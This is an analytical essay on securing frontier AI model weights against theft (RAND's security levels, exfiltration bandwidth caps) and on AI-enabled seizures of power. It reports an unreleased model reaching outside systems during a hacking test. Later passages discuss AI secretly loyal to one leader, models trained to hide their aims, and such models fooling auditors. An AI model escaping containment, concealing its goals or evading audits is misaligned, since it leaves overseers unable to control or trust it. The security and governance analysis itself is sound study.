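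In his ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Less than two weeks later, at the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". He sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) for the trade-secret counts, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

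One employee with ordinary access spent most of a year stealing from a company that spends heavily on security. The case is strong evidence of the risk from insiders, but the court record doesn't establish that Beijing sent him.

No state is known to have taken a leading model's weights in any of these cases. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public had never heard of the vast majority of the big state operations they knew about, and RAND adds that the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Outsiders can't check the experts' claim, but the much cruder OpenAI intrusion also stayed secret for a long time, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

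### Who might try, and how

A RAND team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security officials. The team focused on weights because they hold the results of nearly all the expensive work of building a model, and because they are easier to guard than its design. Many employees need to know the design, and it is small enough for an engineer to remember, but hardly anyone needs to read the weights to use them.

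The report ranks attacks by the resources behind them, and each class can do whatever the ones below it can:

- amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone
- professional hackers looking for easy targets
- criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees
- the ordinary operations of leading state groups, which can run more than a hundred of them a year
- the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority

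Musk's "intelligence agency" could belong to either of the last two classes, which differ greatly. A lab might stop a state's routine attempts to steal its model but fail to stop the same state once that state's leaders decide they must have it.

To show the scale of state hacking, RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It also warns against judging safety by the price of a break-in, because a state that has already developed its tools can attack one more target for far less than the same attack would cost a newcomer.

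The report lists 38 kinds of attack in nine groups. Many are familiar to any company, such as unrepaired software flaws, stolen passwords, or a forgotten copy of the file on a badly protected machine. Others involve eavesdropping on equipment, tampering with a supplier's product, bribery, blackmail, or getting an agent hired. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover. RAND judged eight of the 38 to be realistic only for states, so a company that plans for criminals may never have considered them. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with flawless software can still lose its model through a bribed engineer.

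All this assumes a foreign thief working in secret. RAND says a lab will find it significantly harder to protect its model if its own country's intelligence services have a history of such operations at home. In that case, theft starts to overlap with the government forcing the lab to hand over the model.

### Five levels of security

For each class of attacker, RAND defines a security level that would probably stop it and lists the minimum measures it thinks that level requires.

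| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, a commercial cloud provider's data centers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | No direct reading of weights, two-person approval for sensitive code, at most 20 people able to make copies, two independent layers of defense |
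| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Isolated machines for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof hardware, suppliers limited to the lab itself or extremely reliable firms, eight layers |

An independent layer is a defense that should hold even if every other one has failed. The number of layers doubles from level to level because RAND expects a state to know of many security flaws that nobody else has found, each of which may let it get past a layer.

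In 2024, RAND wrote of the top security level, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and RAND thought that developing the means might take about five years, probably with help from national security agencies. The labs had also not yet fully carried out much simpler measures, such as gathering the copies of their weights into a few monitored places, cutting the number of people with access, and setting up programs against disloyal insiders. RAND thought most such steps were feasible within about a year.

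RAND's experts largely agreed about the security needed against amateurs and criminals. They disagreed most about states, the attackers this fear concerns. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore a compromise among informed people who know different secrets, and nobody has tested them by having a leading state attack a lab that meets them. Even the experts who thought SL3 was enough wanted more security than the labs had at the time.

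### How fast a model can leave the building

A model's size helps the defender, because a large file takes much longer to steal than a blueprint or a password. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte (eight bits). Over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy it overnight, in about 6 hours. If the lab caps the line at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying it takes about 259 days.

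That is why defenders limit outgoing traffic. The limit works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) asks labs to build the limit into hardware, so that it holds even when monitoring software misses the intruder. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

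RAND suggests a limit well below a megabit per second. At SL4, it suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. For the model above, that is 140 gigabytes a year, or about 35,000 bits per second. At that rate, stealing the whole file would take 20 years.

RAND is this strict because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work decently when each parameter takes up four bits instead of eight, and Kimi K3's published file of 1.56 terabytes uses less than five bits per parameter. Many large models also consist of separate parts called experts, only some of which are active at a time, and RAND thinks that as little as a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous abilities. A quarter of the example model at four bits per parameter is 350 gigabytes. Stealing it at 1 megabit per second would take 32 days instead of 259, though under the 5% rule it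 would still take two and a half years. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

A limit on outgoing data also restricts the answers sent to customers. The 5% rule allows about 4,400 bytes per second, or roughly 700 words of plain English, for all the users of a service that may have hundreds of millions. RAND's experts debated the limit heatedly. Some called it incredibly useful, while others said it was ineffective and would ruin legitimate use.

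Later proposals try to reduce how much data a model must send out to be useful. Ordinary language compresses far better than weights do, so a lab can compress its model's answers and set a tighter cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. These ideas reduce the conflict between selling access to a model and limiting its output to prevent theft. The conflict is much smaller for a model that a lab uses only internally, and an unreleased model is usually the one most worth stealing.

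A network cap can't stop an insider from walking out with a storage device, so RAND also wants guards, searches and a ban on phones near the machines. The cap doesn't protect know-how either, because documents are small. Two thousand pages of plain text, about as much as Ding took, are roughly 6 megabytes and would pass through the 1-megabit line in under a minute. Small models are also hard to protect. One with 30 billion parameters, at a byte each, could be copied out in less than three days, and RAND concedes that the whole approach may fail if models of that size become dangerous. Distillation, which later led to charges against Chinese companies, also gets past the cap because it uses answers that the lab intends to send out.

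### Where the labs stood in 2025 and 2026

An outside estimate in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at level 2 or 3, which is roughly enough to stop criminals but not a determined state. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the War on the Rocks article about China's two paths to advanced AI, thought in August 2025 that the labs were still behaving like ordinary technology companies. His main worry in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) was that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models were improving from month to month.

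Anthropic's own aims in 2025 were consistent with the estimate. The security standard it adopted that year for its stronger models was meant to provide high protection against most attackers, but it did not cover state programs aimed specifically at the company.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The company had moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and was moving over a hundred more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to require tightly restricted computing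 clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could.

These measures resemble items on RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5, where labs isolate the weights and trust very few suppliers. Matching some items isn't enough to reach either level, because an attacker can use any gap that remains. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates. But it also notes that Anthropic had told investors about a delay to harden its weights in an October 26 filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concludes that something did change. Only the company can judge whether the weights are any safer.

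OpenAI tightened controls on its systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. The company restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The attackers RAND considered in 2024 were all people, not AI models. Network restrictions that contain a model also hinder spies, because both need a connection to the outside.

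The incident also suggests that a model that is good at hacking could let a criminal group attempt what only a state could do before, because the group would need less skill of its own. Such a model also helps defenders find their own flaws, but they have to repair all of them. RAND sorted attackers by skill and money, and warned that its estimates applied to 2024 and might change substantially.

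RAND guessed that reaching the top security level might take five years, which would mean 2029. Two years into that period, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* had still not settled what the level should require. A top-priority operation by China or Russia against an American lab would therefore have a fair chance of success today, though nobody can quantify it.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

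Besides chips, a thief with the file needs to know the model's architecture, or how its parts are arranged. RAND does not expect this to stop anyone for long, since a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. How much a shortage of chips would hold the thief back depends on what he wants to do. At RAND's 2024 price, a million dollars would have bought about 150 billion words from a model like GPT-4, which is ample for a team of hackers or weapons designers. Reading a thousand words a day from each of 1.4 billion people would have cost around $9 million a day at the same price, which a rich state could pay if it could get the chips.

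The stolen file also goes out of date as the owner corrects and replaces the model, and the thief has to steal again to get the changes. An intelligence service would probably rather stay inside a lab's network and copy each new version than take one and reveal itself by using it.

To build the next model, the thief would also need the training methods and people who have run training on thousands of chips. Ding's documents covered part of this, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. China already has engineers who can do such work, so it could make good use of a stolen model, but it also has less need for one. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the major Chinese ones. A poor dictatorship would in principle gain far more from a stolen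 model than China would, but could do much less with it because it has no chips or lab.

A theft therefore saves China some months, a year at most. Defenders don't have to keep the weights secret forever, only make stealing them take longer than the thief would need to develop a comparable model. In the example, a transfer of 259 days would use up most or all of the time saved, while one of 32 days would leave much of it. The months saved also matter more now that models help to build their successors.

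Stolen weights can remain useful to a spy agency even after better models exist. The agency can search without interference for inputs that make the model fail or disobey, and its findings stay useful for as long as the owner keeps that model in service. That could be many years if the model is part of a weapons system or a power grid.

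## 2024: one fear, opposite policies

Between June and October 2024, four people from the AI industry used the threat of authoritarian rule as a main argument for the AI policies they wanted governments to adopt. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June. According to Fortune (2025), he meant it to be this era's "Long Telegram", the diplomat George Kennan's warning to Washington about the Soviet threat. Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* came out on July 23, Altman's *Who will control the future of AI?* appeared in The Washington Post two days later, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October.

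All four wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, and each had a stake in his own advice. Meta gave its models away, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to closed ones and needed more data centers. Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund that had $1.5 billion by October 2025. Their advice could still be right, and outsiders can check at least some of its premises.

### The chip controls

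The United States had already acted on the same fear. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it intended to refuse most applications. The rule covered only chips that calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data more slowly, until the department changed the test a year later.

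The controls depend on a lead in chip-making that the United States shares with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, and they work only until China can make the restricted chips in volume itself. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the question was how long the United States and its partners could keep that lead.

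Aschenbrenner called the controls prescient but doubted that they would hold China back for long. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he noted that China could already make chips with the same 7-nanometer technology as the A100, and estimated that computing power from Huawei's chips cost two to three times as much as from Nvidia's. He thought China could afford that. Manufacturing makes up less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center, so manufacturing is at most 12% of the total. Tripling its cost would make the data center at most 24% more expensive. But China would also need to make enough chips, and Aschenbrenner treated whether it could as a critical open question.

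Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden-era limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then persuaded Trump to allow it. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none.

### Keeping the secrets

Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the labs has five premises:

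1. By about 2030, AI that does AI research will have produced superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.
2. A country that has superintelligence a year or more before its rivals can defeat them, and a dictator who has it can rule permanently.
3. China can build enough data centers to compete, but it lacks the best methods and models.
4. China will steal both unless the labs become much more secure.
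5. The labs can keep their secrets if the government helps them.

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with between 20,000 and 50,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. But the coalition already had its weapons and trained crews when it went to war. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to build the new weapons quickly, so his military argument also depends on a forecast about industry.

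He also explained how a dictator could stay in power permanently. Robot police and soldiers would never disobey, and AI would use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for dissent, so the ruler would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising.

The practical advice depends on whether the labs can keep their secrets. If they can't, a lockdown slows American research and China gets the results anyway. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold every year. A country that kept two years of these improvements secret would do as well as a rival with about ten times its compute. He thought the chip controls raised China's costs perhaps threefold, so by his figures one year of leaked methods would cancel their effect.

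Aschenbrenner thought the labs could keep these methods secret because only dozens of people at a lab need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works, and a lab can vet and watch that many. Trading firms such as Jane Street already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. Situational Awareness also describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong. Without Fermi's result, the German bomb project could not check Bothe's and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it.

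American secrecy kept Fermi's result from Germany, but it failed against the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos passed the design of the bomb to Moscow.

Aschenbrenner had a good answer to people who said that security would slow the labs too much. A lab that security slows by 10% loses ground to its competitors, so no lab will adopt strict security alone. But the United States is better off if all its labs work at 90% speed and keep their lead over China than if they work at full speed and lose that lead to theft. This supports security rules that bind every lab at once, if those rules do stop the theft.

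In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The public record up to June 2026 is not enough to confirm this. Chinese companies stayed within about a year of the American leaders, but theft, distillation and their own research could each explain that. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that export controls loosened, although Aschenbrenner had expected them to tighten. He moved from writing about these trends to investing in them.

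### Zuckerberg's case for publishing

Zuckerberg's argument, which South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI* quotes in part, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. America's adversaries are good at espionage, and it is fairly easy to steal a model that fits on a thumb drive.
2. Keeping models closed therefore won't keep them from China.
3. It will keep them from American start-ups and universities, and from allies.
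4. So American companies should publish their models.

His mistake is to treat a likely theft as one that has already happened. Suppose a rival would need *L* months to build an equal model by itself, has a chance *p* of stealing the model first, and would take *d* months to do it. The owner's expected head start is then

(1 − p)L + pd.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is nine months, *p* is 80% and *d* is four months. The head start is then 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 months, compared with zero if the owner publishes the model. For any positive *L*, theft eliminates the head start only if it is certain and immediate. Security that can't prevent theft still helps by making *d* longer.

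Zuckerberg also overlooks everyone except the thief. Releasing a model gives it to every government at once, including those without capable spies, and their companies and police forces can use it openly, while a state that stole it would have to be discreet about having it. In a note to Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner objected that publishing everything would give China free access to American superintelligence and let every rogue state build new weapons of mass destruction.

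Part of Zuckerberg's argument still holds. Closed models put allies and small firms at a disadvantage whether or not China steals anything. If a model is barely ahead of what rivals already have, *L* is small and publishing the model gives away little. Aschenbrenner accepted this, since he expected developers to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the best, so the two men's disagreement was about the newest models.

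Secrecy would also be useless against China if, as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumed, China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. In that case, *p* would be 1 and *d* nearly zero. Andreessen offered no proof. Aschenbrenner quoted him to support a lockdown.

Zuckerberg also argued that wide access helps defenders. If everyone has similar models, he wrote, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors who have less. That may be true of criminals, but by the same reasoning a dictator with more compute would have the advantage over the people he rules.

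In July 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced.

### What Washington found and what Chinese researchers built

A week after Zuckerberg's essay, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a study on open weights, which President Biden had ordered in October 2023. NTIA had received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict existing ones. NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, which had also imposed the chip restrictions.

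NTIA asked about marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other technology already make possible. It found that open weights let more people take part in research, reduce the control of a few large developers, and allow users to keep their data to themselves. But the developer permanently loses control of the model. NTIA had no reliable way to weigh these benefits against the loss of control. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it thought this would be extremely difficult even if researchers could perfectly predict future models' performance.

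Nobody can recall a published model, so waiting for evidence is riskier here than when a government can reverse its mistakes. NTIA conceded that evidence of a danger might arise only after developers had released the models that posed it. It advised officials to measure how long open models take to match a new ability in closed ones, so that they would know how much time they have to act. By 2026 the lag was only a few months, which leaves very little time to write a rule.

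*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, November 1, 2024) reported the best-known military use of an open American model. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on 100,000 military dialogue records to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

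Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized". Its license prohibited military uses and espionage, but Meta had few ways to enforce it once people had downloaded the model. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at the company, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. The comparison is not quite fair, because ChatBIT's makers adapted a model that Meta had already trained, which takes far less data than building one. Still, the researchers did not explain how they had measured ChatBIT's performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. Their paper shows that the Chinese military was interested in Llama, but not that it gained an advantage from it.

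It is also unclear which Llama model ChatBIT was based on. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. If it was the first Llama, which leaked, the case is better evidence about poor security than about open releases.

Pomfret and Pang also describe a paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", which means processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. This use is closer than ChatBIT to the fear that a dictator will take control of advanced AI.

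In the same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use Llama for military purposes (RSIS, 2025). Until then, its ban on military use had mainly restricted the US military, because it followed the license.

### Making a lead last

Altman and Amodei cared most about staying ahead. Altman's op-ed argued as follows:

1. Either the United States and its allies will lead in AI, or authoritarian states will.
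2. Authoritarian leaders would use AI to keep power, spy on their citizens and attack other countries.
3. The United States is ahead but could lose its lead.
4. So it should secure its models, build more data centers and power plants, set clear export rules, and lead a coalition that writes international norms.

Altman's argument depends on the claim that "there is no third option". A third option would be for several countries to have comparable AI, with none able to dominate, which is close to what Altman told Levy he wanted in 2015. He quoted Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world but left out Putin's objection to a monopoly. Altman wanted to guard model weights from hackers but also to make open-source models available to developers in allied countries. These two aims are consistent if the open models are weaker than the guarded ones.

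Amodei set out a fuller strategy, which he called an "entente":

1. AI does not favor democracy by nature, and it will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.
2. Democracies therefore need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.
3. A coalition of democracies can get ahead by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and denying its adversaries chips.
4. It can make a temporary lead last by combining military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support it.
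5. It will use its advantage to promote democracy.

These strategies depend on how long a lead lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a theory behind them, in which the leader's AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, and the leader's advantage can only grow. But it can keep growing only if others can't copy what the leader discovers.

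So far the gap has not visibly grown. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that it had joined three to five American companies at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there depended on how many chips it could get. That September he said chips might be the "only advantage we have", according to Axios' *Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says* (2025). The gap may still grow, since AI has only recently begun to do much of the work of improving AI.

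Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months to make sure it could control its AI, whereas a two-month lead would leave no time to pause. By that measure, the lead of six to twelve months that Amodei estimated in November 2026 would allow one such pause and perhaps a second, but a country that uses up its lead this way can't also use it to dominate its rivals.

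The two men also wanted to use the lead differently. Once China saw that it would lose, Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer it a deal, sharing AI's peaceful benefits and promising not to interfere in China's affairs. That might prevent a war, but it would leave the Chinese people under the permanent dictatorship he had described. Amodei hoped to isolate the worst adversaries until they gave up competing, and to supply dissidents with AI that their rulers could not block. A regime that expected this would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage the coalition's AI.

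The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests. He thinks nobody knows how to control AGI, so whoever wins the race will lose control of it along with everyone else, whether or not the winner is a democracy.

### One project under the government

Aschenbrenner expected the American labs to merge more or less "voluntarily" into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. He called this mainly a prediction, but he also argued for it:

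1. Superintelligence will at first be above all a weapon.
2. No company can protect such a weapon from China's spies, and competing companies will find it hard to slow down together for safety.
3. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government.
4. Constitutional government has restrained the people who command its armies for hundreds of years.
5. So the government should be in charge.

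The last step depends on whether the existing restraints on power would still work. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders help to prevent it. But in the permanent dictatorship he described, robot soldiers would obey every order. He also argued that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president in charge of the project wouldn't need them either. This is the strongest reason to think that a single project would create the controller that people fear.

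He did suggest safeguards, including a role for Congress and Senate confirmation of the project's key officials. He also suggested that close allies could join under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent. But a partner can rely on such a promise only as far as it can enforce it. An ally or a legislature would need some control over the AI itself, such as its own copy or a key that the system needs to run.

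Security is the best argument for government involvement, but it doesn't require a merger. The state could vet staff and guard data centers at several companies, and hold them all to one of RAND's security levels. Merging the companies would give spies fewer places to break into, but one successful break-in would get them everything. A merger would also remove the rival labs that might notice if someone misused the technology.

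The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, nevertheless recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's investigation, says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes more likely. His own reasoning gives this some support. He believed that China was not yet spying as hard as it could because it had not yet understood what AGI would mean. A public American crash program would probably alert China to AGI's importance and lead it to spy harder.

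Amadori and colleagues think a state that won the race might not remain stable at home. They quote a warning by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI surveillance could give such a state "an unshakable totalitarian regime". The warning makes no exception for countries that were democracies when they won.

Altman's op-ed avoided this problem by describing AI built by American companies as democratic, although voters have no direct say in what those companies do. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said the op-ed had an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) agreed with him on cybersecurity and export controls but said his proposals did not go far enough. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security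 Agency, to its board. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes the reaction of Edward Snowden, who had exposed the agency's mass surveillance: "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products." By 2026, Altman was also warning about concentrated power.

Amodei became stricter about China and more worried about democracies. In September 2025 Anthropic closed its models to any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it was based. Chhabra (2025), by then speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate about the ban. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has not tightened them, and the best models help authoritarian regimes automate repression.

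In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei doubted that humanity's political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Current Affairs objected that he was still building that power for the American military, under a president it considers an imperialist. Amodei wanted to use AI to weaken autocracies from within, but was less sure about autonomous weapons and AI that makes strategic decisions, because they might leave too few "fingers on the button".

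## 2025: how AI could help a few people take or keep power

Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button" starts from the fact that every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police, clerks and informers to break up demonstrations, read the mail and collect taxes. Any of them may refuse an order, leak a plan or join a plot. In March 2026 Amodei contrasted soldiers, who can refuse unlawful orders, with an army of drones under one person's command, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone* (2026).

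A ruler has most reason to fear the helpers he most needs. From the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats lost power to coups more often than in any other way, according to an interview with the political scientist Steven Feldstein in the Human Rights Foundation's archive. Many rulers have therefore promoted loyal but mediocre people over able ones, and governed badly as a result. According to Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist who writes the newsletter hegemon, a ruler might avoid having to choose between loyalty and ability by using AI to watch his subordinates more closely or to do their jobs.

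If either works, the fear no longer depends on a strong foreign enemy, and it applies to elected governments as well as to dictators.

### Why dictatorships have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan studied the problem before any AI could do an official's job. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, he asked whether the worst regimes were bound to be short-lived or had just been unlucky. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let its people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died.

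In extracts that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that the weak point of totalitarian states is succession. Such a state outlives its founder only if the next leaders are as committed as he was. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let those future leaders see the outside world, which weakens their commitment. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that solved this problem, and that the great political danger was a world government, because it would have no freer countries to keep up with.

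Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. He admitted that the estimate was guesswork. His view of world government is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's case for a single world authority.

Sutskever said in the 2019 documentary *iHuman* that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships", which became the best-known wording of the idea. Like Musk with his "immortal dictator", he didn't explain how this would work, but researchers on lock-in later did. A trained model's goals are stored in its weights. A regime could copy the weights exactly, compare the copies to catch any change, and keep running the model for as long as it had chips and electricity. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that AGI would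 make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) applied this to Caplan's problem and suggested that a regime could manage succession by building its ideology into a persistent AI system, though he thought a regime was unlikely to last for millennia.

An AI successor would also weaken the other half of Caplan's dilemma, because a state whose AI did its research could close its borders without falling so far behind. But all this assumes that the AI keeps the goals its makers intended, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee that for even one generation of models.

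### A coup without soldiers

In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, the most detailed account of how someone might take power this way. They considered AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and robots that can replace soldiers. They stressed that the AI of the time was far less capable.

They estimated how many such workers one company could run. By 2030 the largest company might have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of capacity. That comes to roughly 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers around the clock. That range is too wide to plan with, but even the low end is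 more tireless experts than any past plotter has had.

In the most open kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, AI systems are loyal to one leader and carry out even his illegal orders. They imagine a military that buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a stand-off with a rival power. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Some robots then obey an order that human soldiers would have refused. The officials who bought the robots never planned a coup, which makes the scenario more believable than one that starts with a plotter.

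The proposed safeguards are rules set in advance: AI should follow the law, government AI should serve no party, armies should buy from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The first rule is weakest in a constitutional crisis, when the country needs it most. Courts and presidents then disagree about what the law is, and the rule doesn't specify whose interpretation a robot should follow.

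A leader could also hide an AI's loyalty to him. Suppose a chief executive has replaced his engineers with obedient AI. He orders it to make the next generation of models secretly serve him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually an army tests one of these models, finds nothing wrong and buys it. By 2025 researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Building a secret loyalty into a major product would also have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed unless AI had replaced them.

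To guard against hidden loyalties, Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to audit a lab's models, training data and code, and computer security that even the lab's senior executives can't bypass. The audits may fail if the lab's AI is much stronger than the auditors'.

A small group with exclusive access to the best models might not need any AI inside the government or the army to take power. It could use the models to design weapons, find gaps in the constitution, or hack robots the army already had. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, so control of part of an automated army might be enough.

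The likelihood of such a monopoly depends on how fast AI improves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A lead of a few months is too small to help anyone overthrow a state at the present pace, but it could be enough at the pace in Davidson's estimate. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want several independent groups to have access to the strongest AI, and they advise governments not to merge the labs into one project unless necessary to reduce other dangers.

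Sharing access to a model partly conflicts with the limits that RAND and Aschenbrenner proposed to keep foreign spies out. Those limits reduce the number of people who can sell the model, but also the number who can object to its misuse. A lab can reduce this conflict by keeping the model file in one place while letting a court, a legislature or a rival agency use the model and inspect the records of how others use it.

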